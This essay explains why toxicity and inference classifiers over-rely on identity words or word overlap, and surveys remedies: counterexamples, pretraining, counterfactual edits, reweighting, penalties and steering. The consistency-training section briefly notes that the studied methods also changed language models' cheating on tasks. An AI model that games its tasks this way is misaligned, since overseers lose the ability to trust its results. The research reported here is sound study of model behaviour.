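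Roughly 370 toxic and 270 harmless comments contain "gay", so the odds that a comment with the word is toxic are about 1.4 to 1. If calm self-descriptions are 50 times as frequent among the harmless comments as among the toxic ones, that context lowers the probability of toxicity from 58% to about 2.7%. For a word with an average toxic share, the same context would lower it to 0.2%. The word "gay" still raises the probability, but not enough for the sentence to be flagged at any sensible threshold.

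A high score therefore suggests that the classifier is giving the context too little weight. In Jigsaw's slides, "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scores 0.82. If we combine the estimated toxic shares for "gay" and "lesbian" on the Talk pages as independent evidence, we get 0.80 without using the rest of the sentence. The two figures may be close by coincidence, because the slides may describe a model trained on different data.

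Defaults also become harmful when a model applies them with too much confidence. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could express delight or disappointment. The classifier labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence, and three methods for tracing its decision all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. One example can't show how common this is. Schwartz and Stanovsky prefer to let models abstain or ask for more information, because a model that must always choose a label does no worse by guessing from a single word.

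### Does the association hold where the model is used?

A feature doesn't have to cause an outcome to help predict it in new circumstances. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt compared models on 16 prediction tasks, such as diagnosing diabetes or predicting income. For each task, they trained some models only on likely causes of the outcome and others on every available feature. The models trained on every feature were more accurate in all 16 tasks, both on the population they were trained on and on a new one. Effects of the outcome also improved predictions. For example, Nastl and Hardt don't classify high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, but diabetes can cause high blood pressure, so high blood pressure is a useful sign of diabetes.

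*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) replied that many non-causal features in these datasets had a stable relation to the outcome, while several of the supposed causes did not. The paper also simulated data with one cause and several non-causal features. A model using all the features did better than one using only the cause as long as the relations stayed the same, but did worse when the non-causal features' relations to the outcome changed sign.

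These studies used tables of data, not text, but the same condition applies to words. The association between "gay" and toxicity may carry over from Wikipedia's Talk pages to another site where people mostly use the word in arguments. On a forum for gay people, the word might be more common in harmless comments than in toxic ones, and a classifier that treated it as a warning sign would do worse than one that ignored it.

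Developers can check this with labelled texts from where they plan to use the model. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) works out how many examples such a check needs in linear regression. The number depends on Δ, the difference in error between the best candidate model and the next best. It grows in proportion to 1/Δ with a carefully designed method, but may grow in proportion to 1/Δ² with simple cross-validation. Large changes between the training setting and the new one make Δ larger, so a few examples can be enough to detect a clue that has become badly misleading.

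### Who bears the false positives?

An association can hold everywhere and still be objectionable to use. Bell and Wang call it a true and stable fact that many minority groups are frequent targets of online abuse, but a classifier that uses this fact penalises people who mention those groups innocently. More data about how often the association holds can't settle whether penalising them is acceptable.

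Take a classifier that can see only whether a comment contains "gay". To keep the total cost of its errors as low as possible, it should flag a comment if

probability of toxicity > cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a missed toxic comment)

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the classifier flags all of the roughly 640 Talk page comments with the word. If a false positive is twice as bad as a false negative, the threshold is 67%, and it flags none of them. The association is the same in both cases, so somebody has to decide how bad each error is in order to set the threshold.

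The total also doesn't show how unevenly the errors fall. At the 50% threshold, this classifier wrongly flags about 270 comments, which is only 0.2% of all harmless comments but includes every harmless comment that contains "gay". Schwartz and Stanovsky defend default meanings in general, but they make an exception for social biases of this kind and accept balancing as a partial remedy. A classifier that reads context well would make far fewer of these errors, but when a comment gives little context, using the word as evidence still raises the scores of harmless comments that contain it.

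## How many counterexamples are enough, and what pretraining changes

None of the four views gives the number of counterexamples at which a classifier stops relying on a word and starts using context. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to calculate it by treating training as data compression. Suppose you want to send somebody the labels for a set of texts they already have. You can send a model first, and then only the information needed to correct its predictions. The whole message takes

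total bits = bits to describe the model + N × average bits per label, given the model

where N is the number of examples. The second term is the cross-entropy loss over all the examples, measured in bits.

A model that uses only the word is short to describe but leaves more to correct. A model that uses context has a longer description but saves bits on the labels. The two messages are equally long when

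N = extra bits to describe the contextual model ÷ bits it saves per example

If a model that uses context takes 2,000 more bits to describe than one that uses the word alone, but saves 0.05 bits per example, the two give equally long messages at 40,000 examples. With fewer examples, the word-only model gives the shorter message, and with more, the contextual model does. If context saves 0.10 bits per example, the break-even point falls to 20,000. Without counterexamples, the word already predicts every label, so context saves nothing and no amount of data makes the contextual model's message shorter.

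The saving depends on how common the counterexamples are. Suppose the contextual model is always right and the shortcut is wrong in a share λ of the examples. The best prediction from the shortcut alone then costs −λ log₂ λ − (1 − λ) log₂(1 − λ) bits per label, and context saves all of it. With 2,000 extra bits to pay for, this gives:

| Share of counterexamples | Bits saved per example | Examples needed | Counterexamples among them |
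|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no switch | – |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 175,000 | 175 |
| 0.56% | 0.05 | 40,000 | 220 |
| 1.3% | 0.10 | 20,000 | 260 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 4,300 | 430 |

Between the second row and the last, the share of counterexamples rises a hundredfold, but the number needed rises only about 2.4 times. When counterexamples are rarer, each one adds more bits to the shortcut model's loss, because the model assigns a higher probability to the wrong label. On this account, the number of counterexamples matters much more than their share.

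The 2,000 bits are only an illustration, but the same arithmetic limits how many bits context could save on the Talk pages. About 58% of the 640 comments with "gay" were toxic, so the word alone leaves 0.98 bits of uncertainty per comment, or about 630 bits in total. For "lesbian" the total is about 40 bits. A contextual distinction that helped with only one of these words would have to take very few bits to encode to be worth learning. A general distinction, such as whether a comment is hostile, also saves bits on the other 127,000 comments.

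Compression does not easily explain memorisation. Listing which examples are exceptions takes about as many bits as the list saves, so an ideal compressor gains nothing from it. Gradient descent does not penalise those bits, and Puli and colleagues' linear model memorised its counterexamples even though a simpler solution was available.

### A lower limit and an upper one

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues needed to measure how many bits a feature takes to describe. They trained networks on larger and larger samples, tested each on the next batch of examples, and added up the loss above its final level. By this measure, a feature that a network learns from a few examples has a short description.

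In one experiment, networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. The digit itself always gave the right answer, and its colour gave it 75% of the time. Networks trained on little data relied on the colour, while those trained on more data relied on the digit. When the colour was less reliable, the switch to the digit happened with less training data.

In another experiment, Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so predictions based on the digit could be at most 85% accurate. The colour was useless by itself, but a strip of pixels at the edge of the image indicated which label each colour went with. To use the strips, a network had to memorise 100 different ones. Networks relied on the digit at intermediate sample sizes, then switched to the strips once there was enough data to learn them. With more kinds of strip, the switch required more data.

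So there can be a maximum useful amount of data as well as a minimum. Past the maximum, the network can use more data from the same source to learn a complicated cue that works only on that source. For example, a toxicity classifier might learn the usernames and running jokes of one website's regular trolls.

Across all the settings tested, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden jump. The networks were also small, and the competing features were easy to separate, which is rarely true of the words in a comment. The theory is more useful for predicting what moves the switching point than for calculating it in a real classifier.

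### What 727 sentence pairs can do

The best-known test with real text concerns word overlap. In MultiNLI's sentence pairs, the second sentence usually follows from the first if all its words also occur in the first. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found 727 counterexamples among the 393,000 training pairs.

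The test set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, all with high word overlap. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" contains every word of "The manager saw the tourists" but doesn't imply it. Half of the pairs are entailments, so a model that predicts entailment whenever overlap is high scores 50%.

A second test used pairs of questions. In the training set, QQP, questions with exactly the same words nearly always mean the same thing, and there are only 247 counterexamples. The test set, PAWS, has 677 pairs that share their words but often differ in meaning, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

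| Model | Text used in pretraining | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, not pretrained | none | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 77.1% | 39.5% |

Pretraining clearly helped on HANS, but the models still needed counterexamples to learn that word order matters. Pretraining made them better at learning from those examples. Tu and colleagues ranked MultiNLI's non-entailment pairs by overlap and removed more and more of them, starting with those with the most overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily, and most pretrained models ended up close to chance, no better than the model without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs left accuracy unchanged.

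However, 727 counterexamples are not necessarily enough. The models fell to near chance only after 6.4% of the data was removed, apparently of the whole training set, which would be about 25,000 pairs. Most of the removed pairs had high but incomplete overlap, so pairs that only partly broke the rule must have taught the models something too.

On PAWS, pretraining made almost no difference. Tu and colleagues suspected that its distinctions were harder to learn than those in HANS, so they fine-tuned models directly on up to 11,990 examples from each test. All the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS, even with the full set. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, against 9.2 for HANS, and their grammar is more complicated. HANS sentences also come from a handful of templates, which a model can learn to recognise.

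Even so, the few counterexamples in QQP had an effect. Training BERT-base on several related datasets at once raised its PAWS score from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing 228 counterexamples from QQP, about 0.06% of its pairs, lowered the score to 38.2%, while removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%.

### Counterexamples take longer to learn

Developers usually stop fine-tuning when accuracy on ordinary validation data stops rising. For BERT-base on MultiNLI, that happened after about three passes through the training data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Tu and colleagues got 62.5% on HANS, while an earlier study with shorter training had reported 53.8% for the same model, close to chance.

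The loss on the counterexamples in the training set took more than 15 passes to approach zero. Accuracy on held-out counterexamples also rose until about the tenth pass and did not fall afterwards, so at least part of what the model learned was general rather than memorised. We would expect this delay from LaBonte and Muthukumar's growth rate for XOR when counterexamples are rare, though language inference is a very different task. A count of counterexamples is therefore of little use without the length of training.

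### Which distinctions are cheap

Pretraining changes the second quantity in the compression formula, the number of extra bits the contextual model requires. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) call a feature extractable if a classifier can learn to detect it quickly and accurately from the model's representation. They measure this in bits, with much the same method that Marty and colleagues later used, and divide the number of bits for the shortcut by the number for the core feature. A high ratio means that the core feature is relatively easy to detect.

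The first experiment used a small network and sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was whether the sequence contained a 2, which took about 400 bits to learn. When the core feature was whether the sequence contained a 1, which took about 300 bits, the network made no errors on counterexamples once they made up 0.1% of the training set, or 200 of 200,000 sequences. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers were equal, the network kept making errors even when counterexamples were a large part of the data. That feature took about 398,000 bits to learn, more than it would take to list all 200,000 labels one by one.

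They then fine-tuned language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 combinations of a grammatical rule and a shortcut. For instance, the rule might be that the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut that the noun just before the verb is singular. For each combination, they looked for the smallest share of counterexamples a model needed to become almost perfect. The easier the rule was to detect relative to the shortcut, the smaller this share, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.74 for RoBERTa. When the rule was easier to detect than the shortcut, models learned it without any counterexamples.

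*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in GPT-2 trained with rewards instead of labels. The easiest core feature needed no counterexamples, while three harder ones needed counterexample shares of 1%, 5% and 50%.

These are correlations, as Lovering and colleagues acknowledge. These experiments did not involve making a feature easier to detect and then checking whether the model needed fewer counterexamples. Varying the amount of pretraining is the closest thing to such a test.

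### From knowing a feature to preferring it

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested how the amount of pretraining affects which features RoBERTa relies on. They pretrained copies of it on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public version, which was trained on roughly 30 billion. They then trained each model on 20 classification tasks in which a grammatical feature and a surface feature predicted the label equally well. In one task, every positive sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contained the word "the". Each test sentence had only one of the two features, so the model's answers showed which one it relied on.

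The researchers first checked whether each model could learn each feature alone. Nearly all could, though the models with the least pretraining could not learn two of the grammatical features. So most of the models could detect the verb form. But when both features predicted the label, the models pretrained on 1 billion words or fewer mostly relied on the surface feature. Only the public RoBERTa often relied on the grammatical feature, and it still frequently used the surface one.

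Its single-word experiments included a case where "the" predicted the label perfectly, with no counterexamples. The public RoBERTa usually ignored the word and learned the grammatical feature instead. None of the other models did this. The fine-tuning data can't explain the difference, because every model had the same data.

The researchers then replaced a small part of the 10,000 training sentences with counterexamples, a procedure known as inoculation.

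| Words in pretraining | Counterexamples at which most runs switched to grammar |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 100, if ever |
| 10 million and 100 million | between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | already switching at 0 |

More pretraining meant that fewer counterexamples were enough. Marty and colleagues explain that a pretrained model already contains part of the contextual model's description, so the switch comes at a smaller N. The result also refines the third view, that models represent context but their output ignores it. A model can learn to detect a feature long before it tends to use it, and Warstadt and colleagues' models needed far more text to develop that tendency.

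The preference also depended on the competing surface feature. The models rarely relied on sentence length, but they relied heavily on whether a sentence was capitalised like a title. The grammatical features were simple, whereas judging whether one sentence follows from another, or whether a comment is hostile, takes grammar, word meanings and knowledge of the world together, so we should expect it to need more pretraining, more counterexamples or both.

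### Larger models still need them

The overlap rule persists in fine-tuned models, even though models newer than BERT and RoBERTa are larger and have seen far more text. One might expect it to have disappeared by now if more pretraining kept reducing the number of counterexamples a model needs.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MultiNLI. Both are open language models with about 70 times as many weights as BERT-base. Both scored above 90% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs and above 99% on the entailments in HANS, but on the non-entailments Llama got only 39.2% right and Qwen 45.1%. Their overall HANS scores, 69.6% and 72.2%, are lower than RoBERTa-large's score from 2020. RoBERTa-large was trained on all of MultiNLI, so the most likely reason is that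 Llama and Qwen's smaller training set contained too few counterexamples. The comparison is loose because the two studies also fine-tuned their models differently.

In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) trained large models on data with no counterexamples. They took Llama-2-7B models, most already fine-tuned on MultiNLI, and trained them further on artificial pairs in which every entailment had full word overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on HANS's non-entailments with overlapping words dropped towards zero. What the models had learned about word order from pretraining, and from any earlier counterexamples, did not prevent the drop.

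Recent results for smaller models vary a lot. *UNMASK* (2026) reports 52.4% on HANS for BERT-base with ordinary training, ten points below Tu and colleagues' figure. The model got only 9.5% of the non-entailments with overlapping words right, and the variation between runs was as large as the score. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), fine-tuned baseline models labelled 94.7% of HANS as entailment, so they got at most about 11% of the non-entailments right.

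A developer can also skip fine-tuning and describe the task to a large model in a prompt, which gives the model less opportunity to learn shortcuts from MultiNLI's lopsided labels. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted all the nouns from MultiNLI's test pairs, which should make most of them impossible to judge. Fine-tuned RoBERTa kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy, so it must have been using cues that had little to do with what the sentences were about. GPT-4o, working from a prompt, still kept 56%, so avoiding fine-tuning doesn't remove every shortcut.

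### Examples in the prompt

A prompt can also contain labelled examples, from which the model infers the task without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. More than one rule nearly always fits so few examples.

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen examples each, chosen so that two features predicted the labels equally well. With sentence pairs from MultiNLI, the original GPT-3 followed word overlap in 69.5% of the cases where the features disagreed, compared with 39.2% for a version trained to follow instructions. With toxicity, both versions were about as likely to sort comments by which religion, race or gender they mentioned as by whether they were toxic.

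Si and colleagues then replaced eight of the sixteen examples with counterexamples. Averaged over toxicity, sentence pairs and question answering, the share of decisions that followed the intended feature rose from 39.5% to 52.4% in the original GPT-3 and from 59.1% to 68.5in the instruction-trained version. These gains are small given that half the examples were counterexamples. Adding an instruction that named the intended feature barely changed the original GPT-3's figure, but raised the instruction-trained version's by 12.2 points, more than the eight counterexamples did.

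These models are several generations old, so their scores don't describe current chat models. But the experiment suggests that examples in a prompt work differently from training examples. Prompt examples seem to help the model identify a task it has already learned, and eight counterexamples are weak evidence against a task it treats as very likely.

### Replacing counterexamples with a rule

If words can resolve an ambiguity in a few examples, they might also reduce the number of counterexamples needed in training. Gao and colleagues tested this with 200 arithmetic problems, each giving two numbers and an answer, such as 15 and 19 with the answer 17. Two rules fit every problem, adding 2 to the first number or subtracting 2 from the second, so the set contains no counterexamples to either. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B used the first rule in 65.3% of new problems where the rules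 gave different answers, and the second in 34.7%.

Writing "use the first number" or "use the second number" above every training problem hardly helped once the sentence was gone. The model then followed the intended rule in 54.2% and 51.6% of problems. This makes sense, because either rule fits the training answers perfectly, so nothing in the loss rewards the model for obeying the sentence. Gao and colleagues therefore changed the loss:

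loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss with the right rule stated − γ × loss with the wrong rule stated)

The last term penalises the model for producing the correct answer when the prompt states the wrong rule. With this loss, the model followed the intended rule on 96% to 100% of new problems, although the test again did not state the rule.

They also used the method on online comments that mention gender, with a paragraph of instructions telling the model to judge meaning in context and not to infer toxicity from identity words. They measured performance with macro F1, which weights the toxic and harmless classes equally. With a tenth of the training data, the new loss reached 0.767, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning with all the data (0.761). The method works only if someone knows the shortcut and can describe it, and some descriptions did worse than others. One that focused on identity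 stereotypes and called every other kind of toxicity harmless scored 0.827 on the full data, compared with 0.864 for the best.

### Number, share or variety?

No experiment here varies the number, share and variety of counterexamples independently. Lovering et al. and Warstadt et al. kept the size of the training set roughly fixed, so increasing the share of counterexamples also increased their number. The results can still be compared.

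The share of counterexamples seems to matter least by itself. Counterexamples that made up 0.06% of QQP had a measurable effect, and between 10 and 30 sentences in 10,000 changed which feature a well-pretrained model used. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared Llama models trained on data where a misleading pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the examples. Accuracy dropped sharply in some tasks, for example when nearly all the approved answers were "no answer", but in arithmetic it changed little and sometimes rose. The models wrote answers instead of choosing labels, so these results are only indirect evidence about classifiers. A low share still slows learning, and the share also sets the default for texts without context.

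The number of counterexamples matters more than their share of the data, as the compression account predicts. A random tenth of a dataset has the same share of counterexamples as the whole but only a tenth as many, and ordinary fine-tuning on smaller parts of the gender comments did much worse. With a thirtieth of the data, macro F1 was below 0.5, though the model also had fewer examples of everything else. No single number is enough in general. The number needed in the experiments ranged from none to more than the researchers supplied, depending on how easily the model could detect the right feature.

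I think variety matters most once there are a few hundred counterexamples. In each HANS pair, the second sentence rearranges words from the first, copies an unbroken run of them, or copies a complete clause. About 85% of MultiNLI's 727 counterexamples are rearrangements, which leaves only about 110 for the other two kinds. BERT-base scored 75.8% on rearranged words, 59.1% on clauses and 52.7% on unbroken runs, where 50% is chance. RoBERTa-base did better on all three, but in the same order. The kinds may also differ in difficulty, so these scores don't prove that variety matters. Still, the models learned most about the kind of exception they had seen most often, and little of what they learned carried over to the others.

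The Talk page comments fit this pattern. There were 270 harmless comments with "gay", about as many as QQP's 247 counterexamples. They made up 42% of the comments with the word, whereas only about 10% of MultiNLI's overlapping pairs break the overlap rule, according to a figure that Lovering and colleagues cite. The 270 comments may have lacked variety, if few of them were short self-descriptions like "I am a gay man".

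## Which added examples and training changes teach context

Developers who lack counterexamples can make them by editing texts they already have. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, did this for a classifier that had learned to treat "free" as a sign of a bad book review. For the negative sentence "This was a free book that sounded boring to me", they added a copy with "interesting" in place of "boring" and labelled it positive. Every other word, including "free", then occurs once with each label. Researchers call such copies counterfactual examples because they show what the label would be if one thing were different.

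The method makes these edits automatically:

1. Fit a logistic regression and list the words with large weights.
2. Remove each word from a text that contains it, and use BERT to search for a text with the opposite label whose remaining words mean nearly the same. "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book" are such a match. If the best match is close enough, assume that the word decides the label.
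3. Replace all such words in the training texts with antonyms from a dictionary, and reverse the labels.
4. Train a new classifier on the original and edited texts together.

The method picked 32 words for film reviews, and human annotators agreed that 27 of them really decide the label. The test used ordinary reviews and versions that people had edited as little as possible to reverse the label.

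| Examples added to the training data | Film reviews, ordinary | Film reviews, edited | Book reviews, ordinary | Book reviews, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 61.5% | 88.8% | 51.4% |
| Antonym swaps, words found automatically | 74.2% | 74.4% | 86.6% | 62.4% |
| Antonym swaps, words chosen by people | 77.3% | 85.7% | 75.2% | 72.0% |
| Edits written by people | 81.8% | 86.9% | – | – |

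These gains support the data explanation. Logistic regression has no hidden representation that a better last layer could make better use of, so the improvement must come from the added examples. The weight on "free" shrank from −1.41 to −0.92 but didn't reach zero, probably because the method can make a counterexample only from a sentence that also contains a replaceable word.

Wang and Culotta attribute the lower accuracy on ordinary reviews to the loss of shortcuts that still work there. But edits written by people gave the best result on edited film reviews without lowering accuracy on ordinary ones, so clumsy antonyms may explain much of the loss. The edited reviews are also a favourable test, because the added examples teach large weights on words like "awesome", and those weights raise accuracy on these reviews. Even with those weights, a model that adds up single words still can't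 learn what "not bad" means.

### When the edit changes the identity term

An edit can also raise the weight on the wrong word. Suppose an annotator makes a sexist tweet harmless by replacing "women" with "politicians". At the start of training, the error is +0.5 on the original and −0.5 on the copy. These errors cancel out for every word the two tweets share, including the insult, leaving +0.5 on "women" and −0.5 on "politicians". The pair therefore raises the weight on the gender word. Replacing the insult and keeping "women" would have raised the weight on the insult and left the weight on "women" unchanged.

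Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, compared classifiers trained on original posts alone with classifiers for which edited posts replaced part of the training data. They tested both on tweets containing identity terms and on HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short cases, many of which use identity terms harmlessly. These are the results for BERT:

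| Task and test | False positive rate, original data | False positive rate, with edits | Missed posts, original data | Missed posts, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |

In the first three rows, the edits led to more false positives and fewer misses. Part of this is a general shift towards flagging more posts, which a higher threshold might undo. Better evidence about the cause comes from further BERT models that Sen and colleagues trained on edits to identity or gender words, on other edits such as an added negation, or on an equal mixture of the two. Edits to identity words gave the highest false positive rate on HateCheck for both tasks. For hate speech, the mixture lowered that rate without reducing overall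 performance. Sen and colleagues suggest the confusion about identity words only as a possible reason, but the arithmetic above shows how that confusion could arise.

The last row is an exception. After training with edits, BERT stopped flagging sentences like "I absolutely adore Muslims". Logistic regression trained on the same kind of data did not improve in this way, and its false positive rate on HateCheck rose from 45% to 50%. The hate speech edits turned hateful posts into harmless ones and harmless posts into hateful ones, while the sexism data contained only harmless versions of sexist posts. BERT may have learned distinctions from this variety that a model without word combinations couldn't use.

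### Giving existing counterexamples more weight

Another remedy adds no text at all. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, treat a lopsided dataset as the result of biased selection, much as in the rejection sampling described earlier, and undo the selection with weights:

weight of a text = share of its label in all texts ÷ share of its label among texts with the same identity term

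In the full set of 159,686 Talk page comments, 868 contain "gay" and 57.4% of those are toxic, close to the estimates above. Each toxic comment with "gay" gets a weight of 0.096/0.574, or 0.17, and each harmless one gets 0.904/0.426, or 2.1. A harmless comment with the word then counts about 13 times as much as a toxic one, and the weighted share of toxic comments among those with "gay" falls to 9.6%, the same as in the full set. Zhang and colleagues also took comment length into account, as the Jigsaw team had done when adding articles.

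With the same network and template sentences as in the Jigsaw experiment, they got these results:

| | Ordinary training | Articles added | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive equality difference | 7.41 | 5.29 | 4.80 |
| False negative equality difference | 3.67 | 3.07 | 2.49 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.956 |

The first two columns repeat Jigsaw's figures divided by ten, which supports the reading that the original scores were sums over ten runs. Weights reduced the false positive disparity by 35%, compared with 29% for the 4,620 added articles. So the existing harmless comments contained enough information to correct at least this much of the error, but ordinary training had given them too little influence. The problem with the data was therefore more a lack of balance than a lack of counterexamples.

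On a much larger dataset of 1.8 million comments, weights cut the disparity from 3.09 to 0.09. The false positive rate on the template sentences fell from 3.5% to 0.1%. The share of missed toxic sentences also fell slightly, from 6.8% to 6.1%, so the improvement did not come from flagging fewer sentences of every kind. The disparity fell mostly because so few false positives were left. With 50 terms, the measure can't exceed about 100 times the overall false positive rate, so its maximum was 3.5 before weighting and about 0.1 after. Both scores are close to these maximums, so the few remaining errors seem to have been concentrated on a handful of terms, as before, though rounding makes the second maximum uncertain.

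Weights can't help if a term never occurs in a harmless comment, because there is no such comment to weight. Using them also assumes that the higher toxicity of comments with "gay" comes only from how the comments were selected. If the association also holds on the site where the classifier will run, weighting removes useful evidence, which may be why AUC on ordinary comments fell a little.

The weighting formula requires a list of identity terms. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* looks for counterexamples without one. Networks tend to learn easy cues first, so the method trains one network with extra weight on the examples it already fits, which makes it learn mainly the shortcut. It then trains a second network that gains little from repeating the first one's predictions, so it has to learn something else. The method keeps the examples that the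 first network fits poorly, which are likely counterexamples, and fills any remaining places using the second network's losses. It then trains an ordinary classifier on the selected examples.

On Waterbirds, where most birds appear against a matching background, worst-group accuracy was:

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 81.2% |
| A random tenth | 62.2% |
| The tenth chosen by this method | 91.9% |
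| A tenth balanced using known groups | 92.7% |

Removing nine tenths of the data helped, even though it can't have added information about birds. The result fits the view that abundant easy examples keep a network from learning the harder feature. It also shows that the share of counterexamples can matter even when their number doesn't grow. But average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%.

All of these tests used images. The method might work less well with toxicity labels, because a mislabelled comment contradicts the shortcut just as a counterexample does. The method could therefore select many mislabelled comments.

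### Training on the model's own answers

Weighting and selection can work only if the data contain examples that contradict the shortcut. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied a case with no such examples. From a collection of restaurant reviews, they kept only positive ones that mention "ambiance" and negative ones that don't. They fine-tuned language models with 7 to 70 billion weights on 2,019 of these reviews, then tested them on 4,279 counterexamples, such as complaints that mention the ambiance.

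Africa and Mani next tested five methods of consistency training, which rewards a model for giving consistent answers and needs no new labels. In one method, the model answers each prompt three times, and its most confident answer becomes the label for further training. In another, the model drafts an answer and then revises it. For each method, they measured how often answers to the counterexamples still followed the "ambiance" rule.

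No method changed this share by as much as four percentage points on average, and only about half of the 173 runs reduced it. The same methods often had clear effects on other unwanted behaviour, including cheating on tasks, so the training was strong enough to change how the models behaved.

We shouldn't expect much from training a model on its own labels. Suppose the model gives a review a probability p of being positive. If we draw the label at random from the model's prediction, the label is 1 with probability p, so the average error is p − p = 0. If we always use the more probable answer as the label, the error pushes the model further in the direction it already leans. Neither method teaches the model to stop judging by single words, unless it already resists doing so in some of its answers.

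Two other methods train a model to respond to a prompt containing a misleading cue as it does to the same prompt without the cue. The method that compares the model's predicted answers to the two prompts reduced reliance on "ambiance" by 13.2 percentage points on average, while the one that compares the model's internal activity increased that reliance by 9.5 points. With only 20 runs each and large differences between runs, neither result is statistically distinguishable from no effect. Both methods also require someone to identify the cue.

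This is the clearest support here for Jigsaw's original explanation. The language models had been trained on vast amounts of text in which people complain about a restaurant's ambiance, but making their answers more consistent did not reliably restore what they had learned from it. However, Africa and Mani deliberately created the association, with no exceptions. A model's own answers might be more useful with ordinary data, which contains some counterexamples.

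### Limiting what the word can do

If a single word outweighs the context, the simplest remedy is to delete that word. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, compared deletion with a penalty on the word's influence. They trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, of which 2,027 were hateful. They chose 25 identity terms from the words with the largest weights in a simpler classifier.

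To measure a word's importance, they blank it out and see how far the score for hate falls. They repeat this with different surrounding words, which a language model supplies, and take the average. The new loss is

loss = ordinary loss + α × sum of (importance)² over the identity terms in the text

Averaging a word's effect over many contexts mostly measures the effect it has regardless of context. A network can therefore lower the penalty and still react strongly to "black" next to an insult, as long as the word has little effect elsewhere. Deleting the word removes both its general effect and its effect in context, because the classifier no longer has the word that identifies whom a post is about.

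Kennedy and colleagues measured false positives on 12,500 New York Times articles that contain the 25 terms. They did not label the articles, but assumed that they were free of hate apart from quotations.

| Training | Hateful Gab posts caught | F1 on Gab posts | News articles not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 67.9% | 77.8% |
| Identity terms deleted | 60.1% | 63.4% | 89.8% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.0% | 69.5% | 83.2% |
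| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 69.4% | 66.7% | 90.1% |

Deletion and the strong penalty both cut false positives on the news articles by more than half, but only deletion caused the classifier to miss more hateful posts. The differences in F1 are small compared with the variation over ten runs, while the gains on news articles are larger.

The penalised classifier received no new examples, so the Gab posts must already have contained enough information for it to rely less on these words. That counts against a shortage of data as the only cause and supports the explanations based on easy cues and on unused context. The experiment can't separate those two explanations, because the penalty acts throughout fine-tuning and may change both what the network represents and how it uses those representations. There was less room for improvement on a second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront.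 Ordinary training already left 92.3% of the articles unflagged, deleting the words barely changed that, and the strong penalty raised it to 95.4%.

### Correcting the answer without retraining

A method that doesn't change the weights tests more directly whether the network already has the right answer. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether patients had a certain disease, based on their hospital discharge summaries. For 16 diseases where gender should not affect the diagnosis, changing one gender word changed the answer in 25.1% of cases on average, and in 53.5% of cases for hypertension.

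Their method converts the network's internal state at each layer into a provisional preference between "yes" and "no". It compares the preference at an early layer with the one at the last layer, then does one of three things:

- If both layers favour the same answer and the preference has clearly grown, it pushes the output further towards that answer.
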